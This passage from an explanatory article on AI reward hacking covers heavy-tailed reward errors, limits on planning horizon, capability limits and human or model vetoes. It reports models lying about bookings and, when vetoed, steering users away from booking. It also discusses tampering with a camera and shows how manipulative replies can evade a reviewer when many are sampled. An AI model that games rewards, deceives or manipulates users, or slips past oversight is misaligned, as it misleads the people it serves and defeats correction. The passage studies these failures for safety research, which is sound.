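where P(x) is the probability that the trained model gives reply x, and Q(x) is the probability that the original model did. Always taking the best of 1,000 replies gives a divergence of about 5.9. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a much smaller move can be enough to ruin the score. Suppose one reply in a million has a score that is 1,000 points too high. A model that gives such replies 0.5% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 5 points with a divergence of only 0.04. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recommend a related measure, the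 Rényi divergence, which punishes a large increase in a rare reply more heavily. It worked better in their experiments, where they had made the rewards heavy-tailed on purpose.

A trainer can also limit how far ahead a system plans. Google DeepMind's MONA does this, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) studies it in a test where a system can tamper with a camera. A system that isn't rewarded for distant results has less reason to spend months changing what Bruno wants, but also less reason to protect Ana's pension. Byrnes considers the approach too limiting because long-term planning is much of what makes such systems valuable.

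In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that some limit on very capable systems is unavoidable. They prove that, under certain conditions, a system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause catastrophe because it is so competent, while simple or even random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Finding that amount when the goal is welfare would again require good evidence about how people's lives went.

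### Letting people veto

A person who can reject a plan will stop the assistant with the paint shaker, but subtler manipulation is harder to spot. Williams and colleagues tested a veto by having another language model, in place of a human, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the veto stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, and the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data.

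A veto can also fail when the system considers too many replies. Suppose that 10% of possible replies are manipulative, that these always score higher than the rest, and that a reviewer catches 90% of them. If the system picks from 10 replies, there is about a 10% chance that a manipulative one gets past the reviewer and wins, so the reviewer is a decent safeguard. If it picks from 1,000, around ten will get past and one of them is almost certain to win, which makes the reviewer nearly useless.
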